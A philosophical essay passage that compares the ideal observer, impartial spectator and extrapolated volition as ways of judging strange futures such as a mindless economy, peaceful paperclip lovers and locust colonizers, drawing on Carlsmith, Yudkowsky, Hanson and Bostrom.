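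Extrapolated volition gives the clearest verdict against the mindless economy. People in nearly every era care about somebody's experiences, so their extrapolated wishes would presumably include that someone continues to have experiences. The mindless economy has no people to consult, though its machines may have goals. Carlsmith leaves open whether the goals of a sophisticated but unconscious agent deserve respect. He imagines aliens who dismiss us because we are not "schmonscious", meaning that our minds lack some feature they consider essential. If unconscious goals count, the machines might disagree with our verdict. Otherwise, our verdict may be unanimous only because that future contains nobody who could disagree.

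### The paperclip lovers

Carlsmith distinguishes two complaints people might have about beings with alien aims. One is that they would kill us or take what is ours. The other is that they would do something pointless with resources that belong to nobody.

To separate these complaints, he imagines a group of people who like paperclips. They first appear in the 1960s, obey the law, treat everyone kindly and keep neat stacks of boxes behind their houses. At first they are as harmless as stamp collectors. But they are unusually clever and hard-working, and they come to control most of the galaxies by dealing fairly with everyone. Everyone else keeps a generous share of space, and the group turns the rest into paperclips.

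Carlsmith thinks this outcome would be "a catastrophic waste of potential". He also thinks that someone who woke up in a civilization of peaceful paperclip lovers should mostly leave them alone. These opinions are compatible because how good a future is and how to treat the people in it are separate questions.

Smith's spectator can help us decide how to treat paperclip lovers. He finds no cruelty in their conduct and nothing to resent. Smith says that we can't really share another person's romantic love, because it looks out of proportion to its object, but that we can share his hopes and his fear of disappointment, because we have been in love or could be. Similarly, a spectator who had ever badly wanted something might feel for a paperclip lover whose warehouse burned down. But this sympathy doesn't settle whether a galaxy is better used for paperclips or for concerts, because that isn't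 a question about anyone's conduct.

If Firth's observer must be a normal human being, he would call the paperclips a waste. Without that requirement, idealized paperclip lovers would also qualify as ideal observers, and the observers would disagree.

Yudkowsky's extrapolation base includes only humans. Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky's reasons for including all humans, such as fairness and not being a jerk, seem to apply equally to other kinds of conscious beings who already share the world with us. If we excluded those beings because their values would make the future worse by our standards, we would have to exclude many humans too. Under Carlsmith's proposal, who gets a say still depends on when the extrapolation is done, since paperclip lovers who don't exist yet would be left out.

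The table gives the verdicts on the assumption that the workers are content and that the volition is that of people today.

| Future | Firth's observer | Smith's spectator | Extrapolated volition | Assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing descendants | Undecided, if observers from different eras count | Depends on whose upbringing he imagines | Undecided, if people stay divided | How much consent matters |
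| Competing workers | Bad if he is normal for us, good if he is normal for them | Pities them for what he would miss | Probably bad | Play is part of a good life |
| Mindless economy | Probably bad, if he is a normal human | Nobody to sympathize with | Bad | A good future needs somebody to experience it |
| Paperclip lovers | Wasteful, if he is a normal human | Finds no fault in their conduct | Probably wasteful | Pointless use of resources counts against a future |

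### When the descendants would agree with us

People in these futures could reject most of the assumptions in the last column. A condemnation is neutral only if the descendants' own values, once idealized, also support it. This requirement is demanding, but some condemnations could meet it.

If the flourishing descendants copy people to let them live forever, but the copies are not conscious, then everyone over thirty is dead. The descendants' idealized selves would know this and be as horrified as we are, and their horror wouldn't depend on any modern attachment to consent. The actual descendants might never find out, because the copies would behave as though they felt fine.

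We can also say that something has gone wrong for the miserable workers without imposing our values on them. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith describes competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. In one example, several groups race to settle the universe and burn enormous resources to go faster, though all of them would prefer a slower race. Workers would be in the same position if they all wanted a day off but each would lose their job by taking one.

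We can't condemn the contented workers or the paperclip lovers in this way, but that doesn't make their futures good. They approve of themselves, but on the non-rigid reading so does every era. We also don't have to be indifferent. Carlsmith would fight for joy, beauty and love against paperclips, but he wants to be clear that this would be competing with someone who prefers different things, which doesn't justify the same use of force as defending yourself against an aggressor.

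The present may also be at fault by the same standard. Yudkowsky's list of ordinary practices that a later age might condemn also includes buying mass-produced tools and not knowing the basic laws of physics. If our descendants condemned us just because they disliked private property, we could reply as the contented workers might reply to us. But if they condemned us for factory farming, people who eat the meat and avoid learning how the animals live might have idealized selves who agreed with the descendants.

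### Whether the past should have a veto

Yudkowsky also asks whether the makers of a powerful machine should look at the future it would produce before they irrevocably start the machine. They might appoint a *Last Judge*, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would see that future and answer only yes or no.

His example of Americans in 1800 shows what could go wrong when a judge can only accept or reject a future as a whole. Many of them would have rejected the America of 2000 because of interracial marriage, and they would have rejected the end of slavery along with it.

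Suppose a future has 100 customs that are new to the judge, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of horrifying him so much that he rejects the whole future. The chance that he accepts it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If he is more tolerant and the chance for each custom is only 1 per cent, the chance that he accepts the future rises to about 37 per cent. But someone in the present has to decide how tolerant the judge should be, and a judge who could tolerate anything would be no safeguard against bad futures.

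Yudkowsky suggests that the judge might face a future civilization that has decided infants have a right to follow their own wishes, which don't include becoming human adults. The judge would see weeping parents on one side and sophisticated moral philosophy on the other. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right. He leaves open whether a Last Judge would be needed.

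He guesses that extrapolated humanity might adopt a bill of rights that would bind its descendants forever, even if they changed their minds. But he refuses to write one himself because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

One way to make a veto fairer is to give it to idealized people. Idealized Americans of 1800 would have no false beliefs about race and might not object to interracial marriage. But if they get a veto, ancient Athenians and our descendants could ask for one too. Idealized people from every era would then have to approve a future before anyone could bring it about, and few unfamiliar futures would pass.

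The case for a limited veto over irreversible changes is stronger. Our descendants can reconsider if we wrongly reject compulsory copying, but nobody will be left to reconsider if we wrongly accept the mindless economy.

### Warnings and commands

The Last Judge lets people today object to the future. Yudkowsky also wants our distant extrapolated selves to be able to object to what we do now, even if we can't follow their reasons. In his original proposal, as those selves become more distant from us, their requests to do something lose weight much faster than their requests not to do something.

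Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. We could model this difference by making a command lose three-quarters of its weight, and a warning half, with each step away from our present selves. After three steps, the command has 1/64 of its weight left and the warning has 1/8.

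He defends the difference by pointing out that ruling out a few possible futures takes less influence than steering everyone into a particular one. If we obey a mistaken warning about cheesecake, we can still do almost anything else. He soon decided that this rule, among others, didn't belong mainly in the initial dynamic, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

The rule works very well in the case of the mindless economy. If our distant selves told us not to let consciousness disappear, we could comply without giving up much. Compulsory copying is a harder case, because our distant selves might object both to copying people without their consent and to letting people die of old age while we wait for permission.

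Some warnings also require a great deal of action. "Don't leave the galaxies empty" is worded as a warning, but obeying it would mean filling them. Yudkowsky partly addresses this by requiring more agreement for objections that rule out a wider range of futures. People would still have to decide how wide a range is, and their answer may depend on what they value. We would lose very little by giving up paperclips, while paperclip lovers would lose everything they care about.

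### Values that come from reflection or from selection

The workers' contentment may seem suspicious because competition produced it. We can judge a future by its *content* (what happens in it and what it is like to live there) or by the *origin* of its values (how its inhabitants came to hold them).

Two planets of contented workers could be alike in every detail now but have different histories. On one, people chose this life after centuries of open discussion. On the other, people who didn't want holidays outcompeted everyone who did. If we judge only by what the planets are like now, they are equally good or bad, but many people would trust the first planet's values more.

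Bostrom gives some support to this distrust by arguing against the *Panglossian view* that evolution, having produced minds like ours, will probably go on producing better things. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone who wondered how evolution usually turns out would be on one of the others. Our planet's success is therefore weak evidence that evolution tends to succeed. And even if evolution was almost certain to produce us, the next steps might still be bad.

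But selection helped to produce our values too, and Bostrom thinks they no longer fit our surroundings. People who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and few do. If technology and society stopped changing, we would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Our love of dancing, jokes and poetry may have evolved because these were hard-to-fake signs of health or intelligence. In future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, so people would no longer need to demonstrate them by dancing. If we dismiss the workers' love of work because selection produced it, we have the same reason to dismiss our love of dancing.

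How a value arose seems to matter mainly as evidence of whether its holders' idealized selves would keep it. They probably would if people adopted the value after long reflection, but we can't tell if it spread because its holders made more copies of themselves. The history can also matter in itself. The holiday lovers on the second planet may have starved, and any standard that counts suffering should count theirs.

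### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson worries about almost the opposite problem, which he calls cultural drift, where values change *without* enough selection. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk in which he argued that evolution between species produces more adaptation than evolution within a species, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last couple of centuries, the number of separate cultures has fallen greatly, and there is less war and famine to weed out the ones that work badly. The remaining cultures keep changing from within, but with much less to correct their mistakes.

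Hanson wrote about cultural drift on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, through the autumn of 2026. In one post, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift", he notes that the ancient world respected tradition and was wary of most kinds of change. In another, he warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless we find a way to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. In an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower and says that "we broke it". On his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he names drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility.

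This leads him to condemn his own era. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he says he deeply loves his culture's songs, stories and festivals but sees the culture as broken. He says he will stay loyal to his loved ones but can't stay loyal to the culture's key norms.

Part of this condemnation could be neutral between values, since people who want their values to last, whether they love glory or peace, have a reason to worry if they are raising too few children to carry them on. But this is a reason to preserve their values, and if they could survive only by exchanging those values for ones they find repellent, they could reasonably prefer to decline. A rule that favoured whatever survived would also have to favour the contented workers and the mindless economy.

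Hanson is also sceptical about how much credit we deserve for past changes. In "Mistaking Context for Virtue", he asks readers to imagine elites from the year 1700 given today's technology, wealth, economic options and new facts. This is close to idealizing them, except that they also become rich. If they came to share our values, we could hardly claim to be more virtuous than they were, as the post's title suggests. Their change would also be some evidence of convergence. But someone who changed his opinions only because he became rich might change them back if he became poor again, and we would still have to decide which of his opinions were the idealized ones.

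### Trusting only oneself

Many people fear that artificial intelligence will give control of the future to values very different from ours. Hanson asks whether our human descendants wouldn't do the same by default. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith finds some of Hanson's criticism unconvincing, but he takes this question seriously and reaches an uncomfortable conclusion.

The fear depends partly on the idea that value is *fragile*. Two sets of values can agree about everyday life but lead to very different outcomes when somebody with enormous power pursues each of them to an extreme. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a route for a while, so it doesn't matter which one you take until they separate and head to opposite sides of the map. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer both give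 to charity, but at the extreme the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might spend all his time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

If small differences in values matter this much, other people are a threat too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeated one perfect experience forever, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be worthless. Human values might converge on reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If they don't converge, each of us might have to regard nearly everyone else as a kind of paperclip maximizer.

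A person's own values can also change slightly when he reads a book, falls in love or feels ill. Someone who set out to protect the future from other generations' values, and who applied the argument consistently, would end up trusting only his own values as they are now.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent controls everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly through checks and balances. A commenter on the essay adds that population growth also fills the world with people who don't share our values and reduces our share of power, but doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion.

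This is a good reply to someone who wants to be dictator, but, as Carlsmith recognizes, it doesn't tell us which futures are good. A world divided between staple makers and thumbtack makers has no dictator, but it may still contain very little of value.

### Whether good values can compete

A balance of power might also fail to last. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive long competition even if everyone had machines that faithfully served their values. An optimist can appeal to the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds roughly that people with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. They would gather resources the same way as someone who wants to make paperclips, and later use them for what they value instead.

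Carlsmith's main counterexample is *locusts*, beings who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even paperclips, would refuse to do. Others can't copy the locusts without destroying what they were competing for, and they can't persuade the locusts to agree that everyone should slow down, because the locusts like things as they are. One reader of the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and that ignoring locusts might therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value.

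If locust-like colonizers could outcompete everyone else, survival would be poor evidence that values are good. But our condemnation of these colonizers wouldn't be neutral, since they would presumably still want the next galaxy even after their values were idealized.

Carlsmith warns against assuming that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and keep learning, and perhaps any mind that can do this and reflect on itself is conscious. Their world might also be varied and constantly changing, a little like nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. He still thinks it plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad, and that the best futures would require a good deal of control over it.

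That control frightens him too. He mentions Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children after a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who stopped locusts from ever existing would be using the past's veto in its strongest form, because the successors they disapproved of would never exist to object. The same powers could also produce a tyranny, or a world where nobody was allowed to discover anything.

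An audience member at Carlsmith's talk asked whether competition might create valuable things that aren't on our present list. Carlsmith answered that any specific thing is unlikely to appear by accident, so the new good would have to be connected to power in some way. This seems right as a forecast, but if such a good did appear, a judge who had only today's list might fail to recognize its value, just as a mammal 50 million years ago would have seen no value in a library.
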